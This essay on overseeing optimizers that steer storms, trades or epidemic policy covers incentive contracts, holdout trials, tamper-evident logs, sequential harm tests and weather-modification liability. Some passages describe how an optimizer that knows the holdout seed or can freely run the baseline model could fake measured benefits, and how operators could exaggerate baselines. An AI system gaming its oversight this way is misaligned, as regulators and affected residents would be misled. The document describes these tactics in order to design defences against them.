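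Limits on computation can help expose ignorant forecasters. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) showed that some tests are quick to run, but an ignorant forecaster can pass them only by solving a very hard computational problem. Many natural tests, however, are easy to pass. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives efficient methods for passing large families of tests chosen in advance, even when forecasts influence outcomes. Passing these tests may therefore be little evidence of knowledge. Suppose that announcing any probability of a bank run makes that the true probability. A forecaster who always says 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated and would pass every test of this kind, while learning nothing about which banks will fail. Announcing 0 percent would be just as honest, far more accurate and better for the banks.

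The most practical reply is to compare rival forecasters. Suppose floods follow 30 percent of storms. One forecaster always says 30 percent, while another correctly says 60 percent for half the storms and 0 for the rest. Both are calibrated, but their average Brier scores are −0.21 and −0.12, so the second does better. Babichenko (2026) notes in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* that such comparisons can identify the better-informed of two forecasters and usually encourage both to be accurate. But a comparison only ranks the forecasters, and the better one may still know very little.

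Comparing decisions is harder than comparing forecasts. Babichenko considers a decision-maker and an adviser who recommends alternatives, much like a government and its opposition, when observers see only the results of the decision-maker's choices. If both commit to their choices at the same time, a suitable scoring system can eventually show which of them knows more. If one can respond to the other's choice, no such system works in general. Even a system that works makes decisions worse, because the decision-maker starts choosing actions that win the contest. With two options, no scoring system can both identify the better-informed party and secure more than half of the best achievable result, and tossing a coin would already secure half. An overseer should therefore have the optimizer and its rivals compete on sealed forecasts, not on their choice of actions.

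### A bonus that rewards exaggeration

A contract might combine a bonus for results with a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. In an invented example, each storm would cause a loss of 10 million without the optimizer and 9 million with it, and the operator knows both figures. The operator states a baseline, s, and receives s minus the actual loss. The overseer then deducts k times the squared error of the baseline, which holdouts make it possible to estimate. In millions, the expected pay is

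s − 9 − k(s − 10)².

This is highest where its slope, 1 − 2k(s − 10), is zero, so the operator's best report is

s = 10 + 1/(2k).

| k | Best report | Claimed benefit | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 1.05 | 1.025 |

The true benefit is 1 million, which is also what an honest operator would earn. With a weak penalty, the operator claims six times as much. A stronger penalty reduces the exaggeration, but no value of k removes it. The penalty depends on the square of the error, so a small exaggeration costs almost nothing, while the bonus rises by the full amount of the exaggeration.

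The overseer also can't just choose a very large k. With 5 percent holdouts, each squared error is multiplied by 20. If k is 10 and the loss in one holdout storm differs by 3 million from a perfectly honest baseline, the deduction is 20 × 10 × 3², or 1,800 million, for a service worth 1 million per storm. A fixed fee could offset the average deduction, but the operator's pay would still swing enormously.

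*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with a related problem, in which experts care what the decision-maker does with their forecast. The proposed remedy is to compensate them for whatever they would lose by being honest, which requires knowing how much they stand to gain from lying. In the bonus scheme that is easy to see, because the gain comes from the s at the start of the formula. The overseer can replace it with a baseline B from somebody else:

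B − 9 − k(s − 10)².

The best report is now exactly 10, however small k is. The operator still earns an extra million for every million of damage the optimizer prevents. An error in B makes the operator's pay too high or too low, but gives the operator no reason to exaggerate.

The baseline used for the bonus should therefore come from someone whose pay does not depend on it. This was rarely true of carbon credits for forest projects when developers set their own baselines. That person should also choose a figure before seeing the operator's. If B gives the operator's figure a weight of 20 percent and k is 0.1, the operator's most profitable report rises to 11, and a fifth of that exaggeration ends up in the baseline.

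## Oversight before and during operation

Paying an operator fairly depends on settling certain terms before the optimizer acts, such as who supplies the baseline. A regulator or the operator's client can write these terms into a permit or contract, check each decision against them, and plan in advance how to stop the system.

### Terms to settle before approval

The operator should register at least five terms before the first action. These invented entries are for the optimizer that nudges hurricanes.

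| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Water at least 30 cm deep at any of 12 named street gauges within ten days of the nudge |
| Baseline | 1,000 runs of a named version of a physics-based model, started from public data just before the nudge |
| Holdouts | 10 percent of proposed nudges, in the severe class as well as overall |
| Affected parties | Every district where the simulations change the flood risk by one percentage point or more |
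| Largest action | 2 kg of silver iodide per storm, at no more than three sites |

The regulator should publish how many extra floods it expects the holdout rate to allow. If the nudge prevents ten floods per 100 storms, a 10 percent holdout rate will allow, on average, one preventable flood per 100 storms. Officials will find the holdout rate much harder to defend after a holdout storm has flooded the city. A regulator who cannot accept this risk for severe storms can exempt them, but the operator then cannot claim a measured benefit for those storms.

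The limit should apply to the operator's physical action rather than its predicted effect, because a faulty model can predict a tiny effect from a large action. It should also cover everything that could run out of control. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash limited its share of trading volume but not the price or time of its trades.

Affected people need to hear about the plan while they can still change it. Conklin and Blount (2025), in *Bad Policy Runs Downhill*, argue for public notice and comment before cloud seeding, partly because the people it harms can almost never prove the cause afterwards. Once a hurricane has formed, there is no time to consult anyone, so the regulator has to consult every district on the likely paths before the season starts.

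If the operator retrains the optimizer or changes any term, it should register again, and the earlier results should stay on the public record.

### Who holds the seed and the baseline model

A computer draws the holdouts using a random seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence of draws, so anyone who has the seed can work out which proposals will become holdouts. Suppose some storms have a 40 percent chance of flooding the city and others 20 percent, and the optimizer's interventions don't change those odds. If the optimizer has the seed, it can propose intervening in the more dangerous storms when a holdout is due and in the milder ones otherwise, and it will appear to halve the flood risk.

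Somebody with no stake in the result, such as a national statistics office, should therefore hold the seed. Before the trial, the office publishes a fingerprint of the seed, a short code that anyone can compute from the seed but that does not reveal it. The office announces whether a proposal may proceed only after the operator has submitted it in full. After the trial, the office publishes the seed, so anyone can check it against the fingerprint and repeat the draws. This is a digital version of the sealed envelopes in the Israel 4 cloud-seeding trial. If two offices each held half the seed, the operator would have to corrupt both to learn it.

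A public weather service or health agency should keep and run the baseline model. The operator may read about how the model works and how accurate it has been, but should not be able to run it freely before choosing an action. An optimizer with that access could search for occasions when the baseline is too pessimistic and act on those, and each would count as a success even if the action had no effect.

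### Recording each decision

When the optimizer decides, the operator should record the forecast, the options the optimizer considered (including doing nothing), the predicted p0 and p1 for every affected place, and the action. The operator should also record the optimizer's version, the number of candidate actions it searched, and the name of anyone who approved or overruled the decision.

Ordinary computer logs are poor evidence. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark in which AI judges read the logs of tasks that several AI agents had worked on together and failed. The best judges identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the decisive step 14.2 percent of the time. Logs also rarely prove who wrote an entry or whether somebody has deleted one.

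Du and Chen propose a stricter record for groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages with a private key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. At regular intervals, the system computes a fingerprint of the latest messages and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old message would change every fingerprint after it. If the operator, the regulator and an insurer all keep the fingerprints, none of them can rewrite the record unnoticed. If someone deletes a message, the system reports the gap as uncertainty, so the deletion does not clear them.

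Their system also tries to establish who caused an accident by re-running events without a particular message. This works only if the components can repeat their behaviour exactly and the agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and a hurricane meets neither condition. For a weather optimizer, the record can show what the operator knew and did, but not what the storm would have done without the intervention. A signature on a forecast also does not prove that the operator believed it.

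The record is still enough to enforce the permit. Du and Chen report separately on whether someone had a duty, broke it, changed the outcome by breaking it, and caused harm. A regulator can suspend an operator who used 3 kg of silver iodide under a 2 kg limit without finding out whether the extra kilogram changed the storm.

### Judging a decision by what was known

Suppose the record shows that a nudge would cut the city's flood risk from 30 to 20 percent and raise the small town's from 5 to about 33 percent. A flood would cost 1,000 million in the city and 100 million in the town. The nudge then saves the city 100 million on average and costs the town about 28 million. An official who weighed both figures and arranged to compensate the town made a defensible decision, even if both places later flood.

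People find it hard to judge a decision apart from its outcome, a tendency called outcome bias. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions to students, including a doctor's choice to go ahead with a heart operation with an 8 percent risk of death. The students rated the thinking behind the same decision as worse if the patient died, although those who were asked said that outcomes should not count.

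Knowing the outcome also changes how likely it seems to have been. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not paying. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference. It is safer for reviewers to grade the record before they learn what happened, and to see decisions that turned out well along with those that turned out badly.

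Good paperwork can hide bad results. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the oil company BP had an approved spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which do not live there, among the wildlife to protect. If a regulator judges an operator only on its records, the operator will get better at writing records, and a language model can produce a persuasive justification for almost any action.

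The objection is right that results matter, but a single result is better evidence about the forecast than about the decision. Suppose a reviewer thinks the harm rate per period is equally likely to be 1 percent, as the operator forecast, or 3 percent. One harm raises the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 75 percent, while one period without harm lowers it only to 49.5 percent. The regulator should therefore judge each decision by its record, and judge the forecasts in those records by the results of many decisions.

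### Counting harms as they happen

A regulator will want to check the results constantly, but ordinary significance tests are not designed for repeated checks. At the usual 5 percent threshold, testing the accumulating data five times gives about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The chance rises to about 25 percent with 20 tests, and with enough tests a false alarm is almost certain.

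Abraham Wald developed tests for accumulating data in the 1940s, and a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows how to make them valid no matter how often someone checks the data. Suppose the operator promises harm in at most 1 percent of periods, and the regulator wants to know if the rate is 3 percent. The evidence starts at 1. Each period with harm multiplies it by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each clean period multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The regulator stops the system if the evidence reaches 20.

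If the true rate is 1 percent, a period multiplies the evidence on average by

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1,

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. It can then reach 20 at most one time in 20. If it did so more often, a regulator who always stopped at 20 would end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible when no period raises the average. The 5 percent limit covers the whole life of the test, so checking every hour does no harm.

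Two harms cannot stop the system, because they bring the evidence to 9 at most. Three harms multiply it by 27. With 14 clean periods among them, the evidence is 27 × 0.98^14, or 20.3, which is enough to stop the system. With 15, it is 19.9, and the system continues. The table uses the exact factor, 0.97/0.99, because rounding it to 0.98 would slightly change the longer counts.

| Harms | Most clean periods that still let the evidence reach 20 |
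|---|---|
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 68 |
| 5 | 122 |

The test is slow when harm is rare. If the true rate is 3 percent, the evidence takes about 260 periods on average to reach 20, and about eight harms occur in that time. That is five years of weekly decisions, or 26 years at ten storms a year. At a rate of 10 percent, it would take about 40 periods. So for hurricanes, the limit on the size of the action has to provide most of the protection.

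A good record can also delay the detection of a system that later becomes dangerous. After 100 clean periods the evidence has fallen to 0.13, and it would take five harms in quick succession to reach 20. The regulator should start a fresh test whenever the operator retrains the optimizer. Each fresh test adds another chance of a false alarm, so a regulator who expects five versions could raise the threshold from 20 to 100 to keep the total chance at 5 percent.

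When the danger varies from case to case, the regulator can replace the fixed 1 percent with the p1 that the operator recorded for each action. A harm still multiplies the evidence by 3, and a clean period multiplies it by (1 − 3p1)/(1 − p1), provided p1 is below one third. For example, that factor is 0.5 if p1 is 20 percent. The regulator is then testing whether harms happen three times as often as the operator forecast, so an operator that understates the risk is more likely to fail.

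An unusually wet decade could also bring the total to 20, so reaching that number does not show that the optimizer caused the harms. Harms on the holdouts would help distinguish between these causes. But the regulator approved the system based on a promised rate, and evidence against that rate is enough reason to pause and investigate.

### Planning a safe withdrawal

Stopping an optimizer is an intervention too, and it affects everyone who has come to depend on the system. The best-known example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. *Geoengineering* (2023), by the Council of the EU's Analysis and Research Team, warns that ending it once it is under way might cause a "termination shock" far worse than the original problem. The greenhouse gases would still be in the atmosphere, and the warming that geoengineering had prevented would arrive quickly.

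Withdrawal can also go wrong within minutes. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders. Staff tried to stop them by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. This activated an old, defective program on those servers too, and made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

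Before approval, the operator should have an independent person simulate three options at each stage of an operation: continuing, tapering off and stopping at once. Independence matters because an operator gains from claiming that its system is too dangerous to switch off. If a system is steering a storm with a series of nudges, stopping halfway might leave the storm heading for a town that the next nudge would have spared. If a trading program cancels every order, it still holds whatever it has already bought, and selling that in a hurry could move the market.

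Tapering restrictions can keep an epidemic within hospital capacity. In a hypothetical example, an optimizer has kept infections low in four regions for years, so few people are immune. If it lifts all restrictions at once, each region will need 400 hospital beds at the peak, or 1,600 in total, but the country has only 1,000. If it staggers the reopenings so that no more than two peaks coincide, the country will need at most about 800. Reopening the regions in random order would also help to measure the restrictions' effect.

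The plan should also name the people who take over, set a final date and reduce the permitted action at each step, so that the taper cannot continue indefinitely. Holdouts give staff regular practice at working without the system, though one holdout storm reveals little about ending a programme that has run for years. A deposit from the operator would pay for the withdrawal if the operator went bankrupt.

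### Reports, permits and bans for weather modification

US law requires anyone who tries to change the weather to notify NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, at least ten days before starting, and to file a final report within 45 days of finishing. To alter a storm that forecasters first see only a week ahead, an operator would have to file for the whole season in advance.

*Weather Modification* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined a sample of 111 of the 1,084 files in NOAA's public database. It estimated that 78 percent of initial reports contain at least one error and that 32 percent lack the required map. The form has a field for the amount of each substance used but none for the units. NOAA does not check whether reports are scientifically valid, does not look for missing ones, and has never fined anyone for failing to report. NOAA agreed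 with the recommendations but asked GAO to make clear that NOAA oversees reporting and not the activities themselves.

If operators filled in the forms properly, investigators could see who seeded which clouds, when and with what, which is the information they would need first. But the forms have hardly changed since 1974, and operators do not have to report p0, p1 or the options they rejected. An optimizer could therefore comply fully without recording a testable prediction.

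Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have banned weather modification altogether. *New UH Law Center Report Offers Safe Permitting Model* (University of Houston Law Center, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 to prohibit weather modification, solar geoengineering or both. Florida's law also repealed the state's licensing and reporting rules (ClickOrlando, *Florida weather control ban takes effect this week*, 2025). The state has since told its 125 public-use airports to report aircraft equipped for weather modification (Wilder, *Florida Bans Wx Modification Aircraft at Public Airports*, 2025).

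The ban in Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026) covers releases "within the borders of this state". It would apply to an aircraft that seeds clouds over Louisiana, whether or not the seeding works, but not to one that seeds a hurricane over the open Caribbean and sends it to Florida. A ban also prevents the trials that could show whether seeding is useful or harmful.

Permits are more flexible. *Playing God* (Baskin, 2025) reports that Colorado issues five-year permits and requires 45 days' notice, and that Texas lets citizens complain and can fine operators who break their licence terms. In Alaska, the Kenai Peninsula Borough passed a permit law on 20 October 2026, after Rainmaker's cloud-seeding test surprised residents and officials. By GAO's count, all ten states with recent activity already required some form of approval, although *Climate Permitting Works* (Federation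 of American Scientists, 2026) presents the borough's law as the first of its kind anywhere. *Climate Permitting Works* also suggests that the borough may later need a more explicit standard for deciding who gets a permit.

The five terms above could make up much of that standard. In 2024, GAO suggested using permits to require operators to evaluate their results, but warned that the money and expertise might not be available.

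### Trading controls and the EU AI Act

Trading has the strictest controls of the three fields. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to test their trading programs, block orders whose price or size exceeds set limits, and keep a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders. A 2010 US rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits. These controls are good at catching a program that suddenly malfunctions, if firms apply them. Knight was already subject to the US rule, and regulators fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. Before the market opened that day, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

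The controls are much weaker against harm that builds up from orders that are each acceptable. Several programs that have learned not to compete could each stay within every limit. Firms must also keep records of their orders, but these records do not show what the price would have been without the orders.

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring decision records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must automatically log events over their lifetime so that others can identify risks and monitor the systems in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge be able to override the system or halt it "in a safe state", and that they stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires organisations that use the systems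 to keep the logs for at least six months, which is far too short for a test that may take years.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in a list of sensitive areas, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems has been published and the rest are still in development.

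Many optimizers would also fall outside the rules. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the high-risk list covers eight areas, such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, but neither weather modification nor trading is among them. A system that controls a dam might qualify, because critical infrastructure includes safety components in the supply of water and electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. The list also includes systems that assess the health risk posed by people entering a country, which would probably cover a successor to Eva, the Greek border-testing system, but not a program that advised a government on lockdowns.

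For the systems it covers, the Act would catch an operator who kept no logs or had no way to intervene. It does not require a baseline, so it would not catch a misleading one. The safe state it requires is also a state of the AI system, so a weather optimizer could halt as required while a storm it had already altered continued.

### The treaty against hostile weather modification

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) has been in force since 1978. The United Nations adopted it after the US Air Force secretly seeded clouds from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War. The treaty forbids member states to use environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" (quoted in Baskin) against one another for military or other hostile purposes. In an understanding attached to the treaty, "widespread" means several hundred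 square kilometres and "long-lasting" means about a season.

ENMOD would cover a government that steered a hurricane into an enemy's port, but not one that flooded a neighbour by mistake while steering a hurricane away from its own coast, because the treaty permits peaceful uses. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. The complaining state would also have to show that the hurricane was an attack and not a failed attempt to protect a coast. The best evidence would be the attacker's own forecast from before the nudge, with its p0 and p1 for the port, but the treaty does not require anyone to record one.

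## Assigning credit and blame when causation is only probable

Treaties bind governments, but many operators of weather systems are companies, and anyone they harm would have to sue them. To win, the claimant usually has to show that the company probably caused the harm. In July 2025, many people believed a company had caused a flood.

### The Texas flood of July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose 26 feet in 45 minutes. The flooding killed at least 134 people, according to *Weather Modification Played No Role in Texas Floods*. On 2 July, the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker had seeded two clouds elsewhere in the state. *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding, not a corporation’s cloud seeding* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a post claiming the company had worked "DIRECTLY over the FLOODED AREAS".

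There is strong evidence against the claim that Rainmaker's cloud seeding caused the Texas flood. The Daily Herald's *He seeded clouds over Texas. Then came the conspiracy theories* reported that the flight released about 70 grams of silver iodide in 20 minutes and that less than half a centimetre of rain followed. Both seeded clouds had dissipated by 4 p.m. on 2 July, about 36 hours before the river surged. Katja Friedrich, whose radar method Rainmaker adapted, said seeding material usually stays in the air for two to four hours.

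News reports placed the seeding anywhere from 30 to 150 miles from the flood, mainly because they measured to different places. By map coordinates, Runge, the town nearest the flight, is about 100 miles from the edge of Kerr County, where most of the victims died. It is about 120 miles from Kerrville, the county's main town, and 130 from Hunt, where the river rose so fast. These distances fit the "more than 100 miles" in the Daily Herald and the 130 in Fox 26 Houston's *What is cloud seeding and how does it work?*. The 150 miles in Clark and Doan's *False claims link cloud seeding to deadly Texas floods, despite “zero evidence”* may be a distance by road.

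The figure of "at least 30 miles" came from the atmospheric scientist Bart Geerts, in Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding or dam release*. Geerts measured to the Guadalupe's catchment, which stretches from Kerr County towards the Gulf of Mexico and passes much closer to Runge. Rain that falls on that lower part runs to the sea and cannot flood the hills upstream. EBU Spotlight's *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods* explains that the accusers had a map showing a seeding project immediately south of Kerr County. The map showed the area the project covered, not where the plane flew.

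Many of these details come from Rainmaker's own flight logs, which a suspicious reader might not accept, but the best argument doesn't depend on them. Based on his group's simulations, Geerts said that even seeding during the storm would have made very little difference. Another climate scientist, Daniel Swain, estimated that seeding usually adds around 5 percent more rain, and at most about 15 percent. The water came from the remains of a tropical storm and ran quickly off steep, rocky ground into the river.

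This evidence rules out a meaningful increase in flood risk, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the flood would not have happened but for the flight. A small disturbance can move individual thunderstorms within 36 hours, so nobody can prove that the same valley would have flooded without the flight. The same is true of every airliner that crossed south Texas that afternoon. Since p0 and p1 were practically equal, Rainmaker was no more to blame than the airlines were.

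The accusation still had consequences. Agri-Pulse reported that all seven seeding projects in Texas stopped work after the flood, though the manager of one said the pause did not imply that seeding had played any part. Scientists were already wary of such coincidences because of a 1947 case, in which US Air Force pilots dropped dry ice into an Atlantic hurricane that then turned towards land, killed one person and did $2 million in damage. In the Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald, the atmospheric scientist Bob Rauber called the turn a coincidence but said companies should stay away from any large storm.

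Some of the flood's victims have sued Camp Mystic, a summer camp on the river. According to Law360's *Flood Suits Will Go On After Camp Mystic Control Ruling*, a bankruptcy judge agreed to let the lawsuits proceed after a ruling on who controls the company. Whatever the courts decide, the effect of moving people to higher ground is much easier to establish than the effect of seeding a cloud, because moving people doesn't change how far the river rises, so nobody has to simulate a different storm.

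### One flood under six rules

Rainmaker's case was easy because the seeding hardly changed the risk. Suppose instead that a nudge raises a town's flood risk from 10 to 15 percent and a flood costs the residents 100 million. Over 100 such nudges there would be 15 floods instead of 10, so each nudge costs the town 5 million on average.

In most civil cases, claimants must show that the act more likely than not caused their loss. Here that means a probability of necessity above 50 percent, but the two risks only narrow it to between 33 and 100 percent. If the nudge never prevents a flood, the probability is 33 percent and the town loses. It rises to 90 percent, enough for the town to win, if the outcomes with and without the nudge are independent, even though the nudge would then also prevent 8.5 of the ten floods expected without it. The verdict therefore depends on how the two outcomes are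 related, which cannot be determined by counting floods.

Courts sometimes use a simpler test of whether the act more than doubled the risk. This means the lower bound, 1 − p0/p1, must exceed 50 percent. The town loses because its risk rose by only half. An operator could raise the risk to 20 percent without paying anything, but at 21 percent it would have to pay for every flood.

Judges have occasionally accepted a much lower probability of causation. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure both at work and from the general environment. The exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18 percent, which means the probability that it caused the cancer was at least 15 percent. The court nevertheless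 held the employer fully liable because it had "materially increased the risk". English judges keep this exception narrow. In an earlier asbestos case, quoted in *Climate Change and Causation* (Minnerop and Otto, 2020), a judge justified it by saying that the but-for test can be "over-exclusionary". If a court extended the exception to weather, the town would recover its whole loss.

Under proportional liability, the operator pays a share of the loss equal to its share of the risk. Here that share is 1 − 10/15, or a third, so the town receives 33 million after a flood.

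Under strict liability, an operator must pay even if it took all reasonable care. This alone would not help the town, because claimants normally still have to prove causation. A legislature could also make the operator pay for any flood that follows a nudge within a set area and time, and require it to carry insurance. Alternatively, a public fund could compensate every flooded household and charge the operator for the risk it added.

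| Rule | Town receives after a flood (millions) | Operator's average cost per nudge (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not, if the nudge never prevents a flood | 0 | 0 |
| More likely than not, if outcomes are independent | 100 | 15 |
| More than doubled risk | 0 | 0 |
| Material increase in risk | 100 | 15 |
| Proportional liability | 33 | 5 |
| Strict liability for any flood, with insurance | 100 | 15, plus the insurer's costs |
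| Public fund that charges for added risk | 100 | 5 |

The operator's decisions depend on the expected payment in the last column. Suppose the operator earns whatever a nudge saves elsewhere. A nudge that costs the town 5 million is worthwhile if it saves 8 million but not if it saves 2 million. An operator who never pays will carry out both nudges, and one who expects to pay 15 million will carry out neither. One who expects to pay 5 million will carry out only the worthwhile nudge.

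Proportional liability produces that charge however many floods the nudge prevents, so the court does not need to know the probability of necessity. It also reduces the effect of mistakes. If an expert puts p0 at 12 percent instead of 10, the operator's share falls from 33 to 20 percent, whereas near a threshold the same mistake could decide the whole case. But every flooded household gets only a third of its loss, including those that would have stayed dry without the nudge.

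The public fund avoids this and still charges the operator the right amount, but someone else has to pay the other 10 million per nudge, which covers floods that would have been expected anyway. A government that already insures its citizens against floods might accept that cost. Others will probably prefer proportional liability.

Except under strict liability, the town also has to show that the operator acted carelessly, and the operator's decision records would be the main evidence.

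### Why a beneficial system may still owe compensation

Showing that the nudge did more good than harm might not excuse an operator from compensating the town. Courts have rejected similar defenses. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, a Minnesota case of 1910, a crew kept its ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, since casting off might have wrecked the ship. The ship's owner still had to pay for the damage, because it had saved its own property at the dock owner's expense.

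A city that steers a storm towards a town is in much the same position. In the earlier example, the nudge saved the city 100 million on average and cost the town 28 million, so the city could compensate the town in full and still be far better off. If it refuses, the town's residents are paying for the city's protection. Requiring payment also discourages a city from ordering nudges that cost its neighbours more than they save the city.

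If a city floods after a nudge cut its own risk from 30 to 20 percent, it has a much weaker claim, even though the nudge may well have been a but-for cause of the flood. Governments do sometimes compensate people in that position. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, for example, pays people injured by vaccines that, on average, made them safer. However, doctors can often recognise a vaccine injury, while a flood that a nudge caused looks exactly like one that it failed to prevent.

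Over several storms, the same town may gain from some nudges and lose from others. If a ten-year programme lowers the flood risk of every town on the coast, it seems reasonable to set each town's gains against its losses. The operator should register that arrangement before the first storm. Otherwise, it could wait for a flood and then search for an earlier benefit to cancel what it owes.

### Why lawsuits over weather modification failed

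Nobody has yet had to apply these rules to an AI system that steers storms, but people have sued over cloud seeding since at least 1950. Conklin and Blount reviewed the American cases and found none in which a court ordered an operator to pay damages. Claimants have to prove that the seeding changed the weather, that the change caused the damage, and that the damage would not have happened otherwise.

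Most people who sued over cloud seeding could not prove that it had caused or would cause them harm. In *Adams v. California* (1964), flood victims failed to prove that seeding to increase the snowpack had caused a deadly flood. In *Reinbold v. Sumner Farmers* (1974), a landowner downwind of a rain project lost because nobody had shown that the seeding material reached the property. A Pennsylvania court accepted in 1968 that landowners have some right to the moisture in the clouds, but refused to stop a hail-suppression programme because the claimants had proved no "more than the possibility of future harm".

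Other plaintiffs lost for reasons unrelated to causation. In 1950, a resort owner asked a court to stop New York City from seeding clouds during a water shortage, but the judge decided that the public's need for water outweighed a speculative loss of business. In 1972, after government contractors had seeded clouds in South Dakota, a flood killed more than 200 people. A lawsuit by the victims' families failed because it did not meet the procedural rules for a class action, so no court decided whether the seeding had contributed to the flood.

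The exception is *Southwest Weather Research v. Rounsaville* (1958). Texas ranchers complained that a company seeding clouds to prevent hail was depriving them of rain, and an appeal court found "ample evidence" that the company had destroyed clouds over their land. The ranchers won no money, only a temporary injunction limited to the airspace above their own property. Their claim was about clouds directly overhead at the time of the flights, and physical traces can establish that kind of effect. The families in South Dakota would have needed to show that a flood would not have happened without the seeding.

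Conklin and Blount think causation is nearly impossible to prove, but one of their reasons is mistaken. They cite estimates that seeding increases rainfall by between 2 and 29 percent, and argue that none comes close to the 51 percent needed for but-for causation. Those estimates measure the increase in rain, not the probability that seeding caused a flood. Suppose a storm has a 1 percent chance of flooding a town, and the logarithm of its rainfall has a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding 10 percent to the rain raises the chance of a flood to about 3.2 percent. The probability of necessity is then at least 69 percent, and the town would win under either the usual standard or the doubled-risk test.

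Some lawyers have proposed making these cases easier to win. A state could set up a trust fund, modelled on the vaccine programme, with a table of seeding operations and the injuries that might follow each within a fixed time. Seeding would be presumed to have caused a listed injury unless the operator proved otherwise. Conklin and Blount object that operators would find it just as impossible to prove that they did not cause a flood. That is a good objection to making one side bear the whole loss, but it does not apply if the fund charges operators only for the risk they added. Colorado and Wisconsin have taken the smaller step of treating unauthorised seeding as automatically negligent, so claimants there do not have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation.

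### Tracing heat damage to named emitters

Swain estimated that global warming had made the rain in Texas 10 to 15 percent more intense, which suggests that the flood's victims would have had a better causal argument against fossil fuel producers than against Rainmaker. Blame would still be hard to assign, because thousands of companies and billions of customers contributed to the warming.

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, try to separate each company's contribution. They simulate the climate with and without a particular company's emissions, then estimate how the difference in temperature changed extreme heat in each region and how much the extra heat cost its economy. Axios' *New science on climate harms could boost litigation* (2025) reported $28 trillion in losses from 1991 to 2020 for 111 producers. Chevron's emissions alone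 very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses. The upper figure is more than four times the lower, though even the lower one is very large.

These losses are summed over 30 years of heat, so chaos matters much less than it does for one storm. Callahan and Mankin conclude that "the scientific case for climate liability is closed". In *The Faux Science of Outlawing Fossil Fuels*, Everett and Tomb (2025) reply that Callahan and Mankin simply assumed that industrial emissions cause catastrophic warming. This criticism is weak because the evidence that emissions have warmed the planet is overwhelming.

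The comparison itself is easier to question. Callahan and Mankin count the emissions from burning a company's products, so Chevron's total includes fuel that motorists and power stations chose to burn. Removing all of those emissions from the simulation also assumes that no other producer would have sold more if Chevron had sold less. This may be a fair way to divide responsibility, but it does not predict what would have happened without Chevron. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* (2025) acknowledges that the damage estimate covers only extreme heat. Mankin adds there that the companies' conduct also matters, because they knew about the link between emissions and warming and hid it.

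Better attribution can hurt a claim. Burman (2022), in *A New Causal Pathway for Recovery in Climate Change Litigation?*, points out that it shows how little each company contributed, and therefore that no single company was a but-for cause of the whole injury. Better attribution also removes the uncertainty about who contributed what, which was the reason courts relaxed the causation rules in asbestos cases.

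Minnerop and Otto describe a heatwave in Argentina that emissions had made five times as likely, with the European Union accounting for 37 percent of the increase. The world's combined emissions easily pass the doubled-risk test. But without the EU's share, the heatwave would still have been about 3.5 times as likely as in a world without emissions. The EU therefore raised the risk by a factor of only 1.4 and fails the test, as every other emitter would.

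Burman's solution is to combine proportional liability with another test of causation, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. For example, suppose a flood needs 100 units of extra warming, and 11 companies each supply ten. Removing any one company still leaves 100 units, so none is a but-for cause. But any ten companies together are sufficient, and each is necessary to the groups of ten that include it. All 11 therefore count as causes, and each pays only for its own contribution.

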